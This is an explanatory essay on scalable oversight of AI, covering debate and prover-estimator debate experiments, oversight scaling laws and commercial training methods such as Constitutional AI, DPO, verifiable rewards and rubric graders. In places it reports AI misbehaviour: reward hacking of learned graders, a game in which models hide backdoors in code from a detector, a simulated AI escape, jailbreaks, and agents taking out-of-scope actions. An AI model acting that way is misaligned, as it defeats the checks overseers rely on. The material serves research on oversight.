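At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models, three of them weaker, acted as judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, debate again helped all but the weakest judge, though showing the judge the text helped more.

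In other tests, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the questions covered subjects such as maths, logic and science. The weaker judges' main disadvantage was therefore their lower ability, and debate helped much less. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as capable as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about oversight.

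Of these critique and debate experiments, this is the most direct test of what the theory requires, and it found little or no benefit. There are reasons not to give up on debate because of this result. The judges probably had little practice, and the debaters were chat models trained to be honest, which may have handicapped the one defending a false answer. The models also date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

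Kenton and colleagues did find one clear advantage for debate in another set of comparisons, where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultation, though debate also made them somewhat less likely to believe the model when it was right. A training method that rewards convincing arguments needs judges who notice wrong answers, or it will reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

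But neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes using such methods during training, to make honesty a model's best policy, from using them afterwards to catch false statements. The debate experiments measured how well judges caught false answers, whereas Christiano's plan needed a training signal. According to Kenton and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic project had trained debaters with reinforcement learning and reported promising results, but only on questions about hidden stories.

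### One wrong step in a thousand

Debate can also fail because the debaters themselves can't find a mistake. The 2018 theory assumed perfect debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats or how a ball moves on a string. Barnes and Christiano found that someone defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument whose flaw was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

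Suppose the honest debater is a model trained on thousands of footbridge designs. It correctly predicts that a new bridge will sway dangerously, but it can't explain why in steps that a person could follow. The dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step calculation to show that the bridge will be steady. One step is wrong, and neither debater can identify it. The honest debater has to choose a step to challenge, and 999 times out of 1,000 it will choose a sound one. The judge then finds no error, so the dishonest debater wins.

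The judge can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments. An honest calculation for a bridge that is steady might also need 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one of them must be wrong. The judge would see much the same debate in both cases. The judge would need to check 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the single flaw, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

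Barnes and Christiano gave a simpler example from arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of two primes, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can choose a suitable number X, then claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number.

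Amplification has the same weakness. A person might combine 1,000 answers from copies of a model when one answer is wrong and no copy can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano had hoped both methods could check arguments far too large to write out. They now thought people could trust only arguments short enough to search for flaws, or ones that would still hold despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions couldn't be justified with such arguments.

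### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a new set of rules in which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
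4. The process repeats with that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities are wrong. In the middle rounds, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new estimates. In the final round, they compare the estimator's probability with the person's judgement. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so a prover that has been honest throughout can make up for earlier losses.

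In the bridge example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being right while predicting that the conclusion is wrong. These estimates are consistent if exactly one step is wrong. To earn a large reward, the prover would have to identify that step and give it a probability far below 99.9%. It can't locate the step either, so its argument earns almost nothing.

In practice, the prover would have to split the calculation into a few large parts, then split one of those, and so on. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

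The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend heavily on small errors in the subclaims.
- The honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in that argument.
- The estimator can use the same knowledge as the prover. Irving imagined using two copies of the same model, and acknowledged that a stronger prover could hide flaws from its opponent.
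- The person's judgements in the final round are correct.
- Training leads the models to play the game close to optimally.

Stability is the most restrictive assumption. Suppose eight of twelve studies found that a drug works. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. If each result has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, even if the errors are related. With the same error rate, a chain of twelve steps that all have to be right could fail up to 12% of the time. For a chain of 1,000 steps, a 1% error rate gives no useful guarantee.

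The rules reject unstable arguments, whether honest or dishonest, because they can't distinguish between the two. An honest prover may therefore lose if its only argument is a long chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because it makes the method less useful but not less safe.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

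It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) showed that enough independent evidence can provide a stable argument, but left open how often people could find such evidence in practice. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem, because the new rules don't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed, and added that most experiments since then had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. UK AISI still considers every current debate protocol insufficient in some way.

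A first attempt to train models under the new rules ran into more basic problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long stories, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

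Guan and Hou attributed this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, but did not consider it a refutation of the method. The result is weak evidence in any case, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the debates were too short to test whether a prover could hide a flaw.

### How far behind can the overseer be?

Even without obfuscated arguments, an overseer might simply be too weak. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and gave each player a rating like those used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

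P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O) / 400)),

where M is the model's rating at the game and O is the overseer's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance. If the model is 400 points ahead, the chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers had models of different strengths play four games. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In another game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another tried to detect it. General ability helped the model hiding the backdoor more than the model looking for it, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. The other games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

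Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers similar to the one in Christiano's plan. An overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and every step has to succeed. For a final model whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's, they estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps for each game at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape. The debate figure is high partly because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

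Whether more steps help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The formula gives these chances of getting through the whole chain:

| Number of steps | Neither side has an advantage | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
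| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 27% |

With four steps, each overseer faces a model with a general rating 200 points higher. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. The chance that all four overseers win is 0.76^4, or about 33%. With eight steps, each overseer is more likely to win, but all eight must win.

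If neither side has an advantage, extra steps only make failure more likely. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if checking is considerably easier than deceiving the checker, and even then the best result in this example is one in three. The calculation treats each step as independent, which may be wrong because one bad overseer could corrupt the next. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps with real models and calculated the results for longer chains.

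### More than one round

None of these experiments from 2022 onwards ran the full cycle of amplification and distillation more than once. The 2018 puzzle experiments repeated the cycle, with a short program in place of the person, and the model kept improving despite small losses of accuracy. The 2021 book project ran only part of the cycle, and mistakes accumulated from level to level.

McAleese and colleagues described their critic as "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether a second step would work. Guan and Hou trained their smallest models for up to 100 iterations, but the estimator's errors fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

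The most encouraging result over several rounds came from an OpenAI experiment that Leike described in his talk. One model learned to solve school maths problems correctly, and another learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. Both were trained to convince a small checking model, which learned to tell their solutions apart. People then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. Over successive rounds of the models' training, people's judgements became faster and more accurate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers made people less accurate. However, the solver ended up well short of the ability the researchers thought they could have got from it.

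That experiment used an answer key in every round, so the checker's mistakes could not become the standard for judging the next model. In amplification, mistakes could carry over because each overseer relies on a model trained by the previous overseer. Nobody has yet measured whether those errors shrink or grow on realistic tasks.

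## 2022 to 2026: what replaced the human judge in commercial training

While researchers were testing whether a model could help people judge, AI companies were giving much of the judging to models and programs. This made feedback cheaper and, in some subjects, more accurate. Some of the new methods look a lot like amplification, and one company has adopted the name.

But each of them lacks at least one feature of Christiano's plan, in which a person judges with the current model's help, the next model becomes a better helper, and no outside check defines success.

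### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published the first of these methods within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking anyone to label answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a language model used them to judge answers. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

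They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful, including with harmful requests. The rest of the training had two stages:

1. Critique and revision. The model answered a request meant to provoke it, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then picked a principle at random and had the model criticise its answer and rewrite it. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 requests, and trained another model to imitate the rewritten answers along with some ordinary helpful ones.
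2. AI comparisons. The new model wrote two answers to each request, and a feedback model chose between them using another randomly picked principle. A reward model learned from these choices, and the remaining steps were ordinary RLHF.

People still made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the feedback model made the 182,831 for harmlessness.

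The feedback model gave a probability for each choice, so the reward model could also learn from its uncertainty. Having the feedback model reason in writing first improved its judgement, but usually left it almost certain of one answer. To match a 99% probability that one answer is better, a reward model has to score that answer 4.6 points higher. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the difference to about 0.4 points. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

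Crowdworkers found the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. But the comparison somewhat favoured it, because the raters who trained the older chatbot had rewarded evasive answers, while the people who compared the two had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection. Better instructions for the original raters might have closed part of the gap. Too much training also made the chatbot add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative requests.

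The written reasoning in the second stage is the better parallel to amplification, since it made the judge slower and more accurate. The critiques look more like amplification, because the model does extra work to improve an answer and another model learns to give the improved answer directly. But the critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without one. In neither stage did a person judge harm with the model's help, and the finished chatbot didn't become the judge for a more capable successor.

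Bai and colleagues cited amplification as a related proposal. They wrote that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor keeps up with them in ability and stays aligned. Christiano's inductive argument depends on nearly the same two conditions, and the paper's 16 written principles don't guarantee either.

### Direct preference optimisation

Another change simplified training without changing who judged the outputs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

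They started from the best possible policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies the original model's probability for each text by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + c(x).

As before, π is the policy and ρ is the original model. The last term, c(x), is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace a reward model, and training adjusts them until they predict which answer people chose.

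Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B. The difference in reward is 0.1 × log(4), or about 0.14, so the policy predicts that people will prefer A about 53% of the time.

Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, matched or beat standard RLHF on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 1* that the method gets at least 80% of the final performance with far less work, and it was the dominant method for training openly available models in 2024. It normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the fresh feedback that stopped the Atari agents from exploiting loopholes.

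Reinforcement learning from comparisons does not affect the case for amplification, because the training procedure is the same whether the comparisons come from a hurried contractor, another model or an engineer with a dozen AI assistants.

### Rewards from an answer key

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that the reward model in RLHF is "just a vibe check" that a policy soon learns to game (quoted in Willison, *Andrej Karpathy*). He thought nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on real rewards in an open domain at scale, because such rewards are hard to obtain.

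Within six months, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much real rewards could improve a model's mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that had only learned to predict text, with no example answers to imitate. One reward came from a program that compared the model's final answer to each maths problem with the known one, or ran its code against tests. The model received a second reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

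The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm then worked out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the reward counts only correctness, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, earning 1 point each. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

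Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, and no one had to judge any of them. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward didn't depend on how it reached an answer.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for this part of the training because they had seen models exploit them during long runs. They concluded that reinforcement learning could take machines beyond human ability on any task that a program can check reliably. For tasks like writing, they considered the lack of a dependable reward an open problem.

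This gets around the limits of human judgement without requiring a better human judge. In the terms of the 2018 amplification paper, it makes much better use of tasks that already had an algorithmic training signal, but it doesn't create a signal for tasks that lack one. For the footbridge, a program can calculate the force on the north joint from given loads, but someone still has to decide whether those are the right loads and whether the report has overlooked a dangerous stage of construction.

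### What DeepSeek still used preferences for

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at tasks like writing. To make the more polished DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added example conversations, further rounds of training and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the helpfulness comparisons instead of contractors. It judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

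That final stage mostly improved how the model handled general requests. Its score on ArenaHard, a test in which another model compares answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on AIME math problems rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Part of the ArenaHard gain may come from training for the test, since DeepSeek's model judged the training pairs using the ArenaHard prompt format.

RLHF was the main part of InstructGPT's training. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the corresponding step was a short phase near the end, in which a model compared the responses instead of people.

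### Checklists for model graders

Many useful tasks have no answer key but have requirements that a grader can check one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each question its own rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 items. A strong model wrote the items from a reference answer and marked how important each one was. A smaller model then used the checklist to grade the answers of the model being trained.

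In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the items an answer satisfies divided by the total weight. A short rubric for the footbridge report might be:

| Item | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the load on the north joint with its strength | Essential | 1.0 |
| Avoids presenting guesses about the soil as measurements | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Covers every stage of construction | Important | 0.7 |
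| Includes a one-page summary | Optional | 0.3 |

A report scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90, if it omits only the summary, and 0.66 if it omits only the comparison for the joint. A serious flaw that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several training signals on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| What the grader used in training | Score on HealthBench |
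|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A checklist and a reference answer each added about eight points, and using both added twelve. Rubrics written by the model worked about as well as those written by people, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. The test favors this method because it grades answers with the same kind of checklist. It is more reassuring that a model trained on science rubrics also did better on multiple-choice questions, where scores don't depend on a grader's taste.

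Of these methods, rubrics come closest to task decomposition because they divide one difficult judgement into several easier ones. They helped the weakest graders most, which is encouraging for supervising a stronger model. But the best results came from showing the grader the whole checklist and asking for a single score, so the advantage didn't come from grading each item separately. The rubrics also relied on a stronger model and a reference answer, whereas amplification has to work when neither is available.

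A policy can also learn to satisfy the grader without satisfying the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this problem and treats the rubric score as a proxy for quality.

An answer key is a rubric with only one item, and developers can combine answer keys with other rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right. It also reports that a mixture of verifiable rewards and rubrics has outperformed either alone.

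### How much human comparison data remains

Lambert tells students that RLHF was named for human feedback, but that much of the feedback now comes from AI. Comparisons are still common. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million of them, along with about 10,000 prompts for training with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes an overall trend towards more computing at every stage, with a growing share for verifiable rewards, and in 2026 towards training agents on tasks with many steps.

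The different rewards are also hard to separate in practice. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* contrasts a question about economics, where a grader has to judge clarity and completeness, with the sum of the primes below 20, where only the answer 77 is rewarded. It adds that the distinction is rarely this clean in real training, which mixes several kinds of reward.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike similarly wrote that models were already working as reward models, judges in constitutional AI, and monitors of other models after release.

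It is hard to establish how many human comparisons the largest companies still collect, but the published methods show that people have taken on other jobs. They write the principles, the reference answers and some of the rubrics, and DeepSeek used human annotators to create examples for tasks without a reliable reward. These people set standards that a model or program applies millions of times, and they may never see the answers it approves.

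### Is reasoning training amplification under another name?

A reasoning model gets better answers when it thinks for longer. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that each tenfold increase in the computing OpenAI's o1 used per problem added about the same number of points to its accuracy on AIME. A developer can train the next model to reach those better answers more directly, then let it think for longer, in a loop that resembles amplification and distillation.

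Deep Cogito, an AI company, calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the company uses extra computing to get better solutions from a model, then trains the model to produce them without the extra computing. Its founder likened this to the self-play of Google's Go program AlphaGo. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) applies the method to models with up to 671 billion parameters and describes the model as "internalizing the reasoning process" instead of just searching for longer.

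Christiano has sometimes defined iterated amplification loosely enough to include this. In an online discussion, he described it as a very general framework that pairs any procedure for making an agent more capable with any procedure for training a fast agent on the result. He didn't consider the human essential, and he expected training methods to take this form even if nobody read his work.

In a 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with expert iteration, the method that trained AlphaGo Zero to imitate its own slow search. They said the key difference was that amplification has no external objective. OpenAI wrote at the time that expert iteration "reinforces an existing training signal", while amplification builds one up.

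By that test, DeepSeek-R1 belongs with expert iteration, and it doesn't need an elaborate search. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* summed up the apparent recipe as "guess & check". A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and the answer key shows which attempt to reinforce. Without the key, there would be no reason to trust a correct answer over the wrong ones.

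Some researchers have tried training without an answer key by rewarding whichever answer most of the model's attempts agree on. On four base models, this worked about as well as verifiable rewards. Over longer runs, training can collapse because a model can make its attempts agree without making them right. Christiano's proposal to combine copies by voting had the same weakness. Like amplification, these experiments have no external check, but they also have no person whose judgement could correct a mistaken majority.

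Sceptics also object that training with verifiable rewards may only make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, leaving no real amplification to distil. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers does encourage better reasoning. If they are right, the loop can raise a model's ability, but training still measures success against an answer key.

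In a forum discussion about why companies had turned to verifiable rewards instead of amplification, one participant gave a more basic explanation. They argued that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and that getting evidence from the world often takes much less effort than working everything out by thinking. They conceded that a large part of reasoning training is working something out slowly and then learning to do it faster.

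The resemblance therefore holds for ability but is weak for alignment. Christiano hoped that each round would preserve a model's willingness to do what people want, including on questions with no known answer. Training against an answer key can make a model better at mathematics without providing any evidence about whether it keeps that willingness.

### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

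Current AI agents can split a large job among several copies of a model, which is called task decomposition. One copy might plan the review of a footbridge, assign each joint to another copy, and combine their findings into a report. The group may do better work than any one copy could.

The absence of a person in the planning role doesn't rule out amplification. The 2018 paper expected that a sophisticated model might eventually take over even the choice of useful subquestions. What matters more is what happens to the finished report:

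- If the customer simply receives it, no model learns from the work, so there is no distillation.
- If the company keeps the reports that pass an automatic check and trains the next model on them, it is doing expert iteration with a team instead of a search.
- If an engineer uses the copies' findings to judge which reports are sound, and the next model learns from those judgements and then helps with harder ones, it is amplification.

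Some sceptics doubt that such teams will work well even as products, because dividing a problem sensibly is often hard. A successful team would be good evidence against that view, but it would not show whether training on the team's work keeps the next model aligned.

The table compares these methods with ordinary RLHF and with Christiano's plan.

| Method | Who judges | Does a model help the judge? | Do rounds repeat with a stronger judge? | Is there an external check? |
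|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Contractors | No | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | The model judges harm itself, sometimes after written reasoning | Not in the 2022 experiments | No |
| Direct preference optimisation | Whoever made the comparisons | Depends on how they made them | Not as part of the method | No |
| Verifiable rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A program | No | No, the checker stays the same | Yes |
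| Rubric graders | A model with a checklist | Yes, a stronger model usually writes the checklist | Not in the 2025 experiments | Partly, when the checklist comes from a reference answer |
| Delegation among agents | The planning copy, then the customer | Yes, other copies do parts of the work | Only if developers train on the results | Depends on the task |
| Iterated amplification, as planned | A person | Yes, copies of the current model | Yes | No |

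## What commercial success can show about the theory

None of the methods that companies adopted runs Christiano's whole loop, so the evidence on whether the theory behind it is sound comes from some small experiments and from RLHF's technical and commercial success. That success is weaker evidence for or against the theory than it looks, because the theory makes several separate claims and RLHF depends on only some of them. RLHF's success might count in favour of the amplification program, which produced it, or against the program, since RLHF succeeded without amplification.

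### Five claims

The plan needs at least these five things to be true:

- Learning from expensive judgements is affordable.
- A person helped by models judges better than either would alone, at every level of ability the models reach.
- Distillation keeps the overseer's intentions, even in situations unlike those in training.
- Errors stay bounded from round to round.
- The whole process is cheap enough to compete with less careful training.

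RLHF's success directly tests only the claim about affordability. The test was meaningful because informed people thought the method might fail. Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments, recalled in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that he had thought it reasonably likely the method wouldn't really work. He was thinking of generative adversarial networks, an earlier way of training image generators. At first, these networks worked only on very small datasets, and many researchers spent years learning to keep their training stable.

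Even so, RLHF tested only whether people could supply enough feedback when the judgements were ordinary. If a bridge engineer needed a month for each judgement, it would take 2,750 years to make 33,000 of them, the number of prompts ranked for InstructGPT. Iterated amplification was supposed to reduce the human time needed by using copies of a model, but no product has depended on whether it can.

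InstructGPT's raters worked without a model's help, so its success is no evidence that such help improves human judgement. Experiments on model assistance are better evidence, but their results are mixed. CriticGPT made code reviewers more thorough, while debate did little to help judges who lacked ability rather than information.

The "at every level of ability" part of the claim is harder to test, because an experiment can cover only the levels that exist. Christiano gave a reason for optimism in a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He argued that the model that makes plans and the model that helps people judge them could be two parts of one network, trained on the same data. If the planner learns to think a year ahead, the same training should also teach the helper. Alfour expected the planner to pick up skills by acting in the world, in ways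 that nobody could predict or control. Christiano had a related worry, and was working on cases where the planner understands something that the helper doesn't use in its answers. Chatbots trained on contractors' rankings can't settle whether the helper would keep up with the planner.

RLHF does test a weak version of the claim about distillation. Models carry some of what they learn into new situations, as InstructGPT did when it followed instructions about computer code. But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF had not protected models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their restrictions.

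Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar weakness three years later in *An Alien Mind*. In current training, he writes, a model usually judges another model's actions against a written specification. He considers this very effective on average but sometimes brittle. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of their training. Christiano's plan needs good behaviour on inputs nobody anticipated, but a company can sell a product that behaves well on average. The claim about distillation could therefore be false without hurting sales.

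InstructGPT and ChatGPT also provide little evidence about errors over many rounds, because OpenAI repeated the training with the same kind of overseer. In other work, errors stayed small in the 2018 puzzles but accumulated in the book summaries. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that models with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated mistakes than people do. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all copies share one in ten of their mistakes, the vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring this below 0.1%.

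InstructGPT's small training overhead did not include the cost of an amplified overseer. RLHF's success may also have made it harder for amplification to compete. In 2017 the rival was an unsafe system that nobody had yet built, but an amplified system would now have to compete with assistants that customers already like and that cost much less to supervise.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

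Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a theory depends on how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true, compared with how likely it would be if the theory were false. The figures here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone gives the whole amplification theory a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, they think RLHF had an 80% chance of succeeding commercially, since products fail for all sorts of reasons. If it is unsound, they put the chance at 75%. The two figures are close because ChatGPT would have had the same underlying model, the same free website and the same contractors even if amplification was bound to break down in its tenth round. After RLHF succeeds, the probability that the theory is sound is

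(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 0.240 / 0.765 ≈ 31%.

Only the ratio of 0.80 to 0.75 matters, so success rates of 40% and 37.5% would give the same answer. Someone who started from 50%, the top of Christiano's 2017 estimate, would end up at about 52%.

More successes of the same kind would add very little evidence. It would take 36 independent successes to raise a probability of 30% to about 81%. These wouldn't be independent, because once ChatGPT had sold well, it was unsurprising that other companies' chatbots did too.

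One well-chosen experiment could do as much. Suppose a team runs five rounds of amplification on a difficult task. Outside graders know the answers, but the person and the models never see them. Suppose also that accuracy has a 50% chance of rising in every round if the theory is sound, but only a 5% chance if it isn't. If accuracy does rise in every round, a 30% probability that the theory is sound becomes 81%. Otherwise, it falls to 18%. The experiment would be informative even without commercial success, because steady improvement would be unlikely if the theory were unsound.

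The 31% figure applies to someone who had few doubts about affordability by the time ChatGPT came out. Someone who doubted it in 2016 should have changed their estimate more. If this person gave each of the five claims a 79% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 30%. Proof that learning from human judgements is affordable would raise that to about 38%, and evidence of affordability alone could raise it no further, because the other four claims would still be uncertain. Most of this increase should have come from the experiments of 2017 to 2020, before there was a product to sell.

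### Which parts of a theory get the credit

Philosophers have long argued over a more general version of this problem. Scientific realists believe the best scientific theories are at least approximately true, and many argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Some critics call this argument a base rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains the fallacy with a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten.

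Suppose 1 person in 100 has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the test will pick out all 10 who are ill and 99 who are not, so a positive result means only about a 9% chance of having the disease, not 90%. Commercial success is a much worse test, because with the figures used for RLHF it gives a false positive 75% of the time.

Some realists make a more modest claim. Philip Kitcher holds that a theory's success supports only the parts that helped to produce it. Stathis Psillos similarly argues that the successes of past theories did not depend on their false parts. On this view, ChatGPT's success supports the idea that a model can learn a lot from people's comparisons, but not the idea that a person with a thousand assistants can judge a bridge.

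Sadi Carnot's work on heat engines, published in 1824, is a good example of a sound result reached with a false theory. Carnot thought of heat as caloric, a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and whose total amount never changes. From this he worked out that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency. In modern terms the maximum is

1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin can turn at most a third of its heat into work. If it takes in 900 joules, it can do 300 joules of work and has to give off the other 600. According to the caloric theory, it would do the work and still give off all 900.

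Physicists kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines after they abandoned caloric, the fluid he had assumed heat to be. The limit didn't depend on caloric existing, and working engines had never been good evidence that it existed. RLHF could similarly remain useful even if amplification turns out to be impossible.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of the caloric theory contributed to its successes. Some argue that the belief that heat is a material fluid, which later physicists rejected, was central to them. Votsis and Schurz (2011), in *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, checked which of the theory's apparently productive claims survived into the modern theory. Their findings favoured the view that theories can at best reveal the structure of the unobservable world. Dubian Cañas has since tried to resolve the dispute using standards for comparing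 rival interpretations of texts by two of the theory's defenders.

### Picking the winners afterwards

The main objection to Kitcher's approach is that realists may be choosing the working parts in hindsight, by looking at what later science kept. P. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, argues that scientists are poor judges of which parts these are while a theory is still in use. James Clerk Maxwell considered a material ether essential because he insisted that energy passing between two bodies must be in some material medium on the way. Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued that cells could differ only if they received different hereditary material.

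All three were wrong about what their theories needed. Present-day scientists may be no better at telling which of their own ideas are essential.

This objection applies to RLHF too. Christiano's 2017 plan relied on a stronger overseer to make each agent more capable, but the products didn't use one. The list of working parts may still be too long. Direct preference optimisation removed the separate reward model, and people still disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

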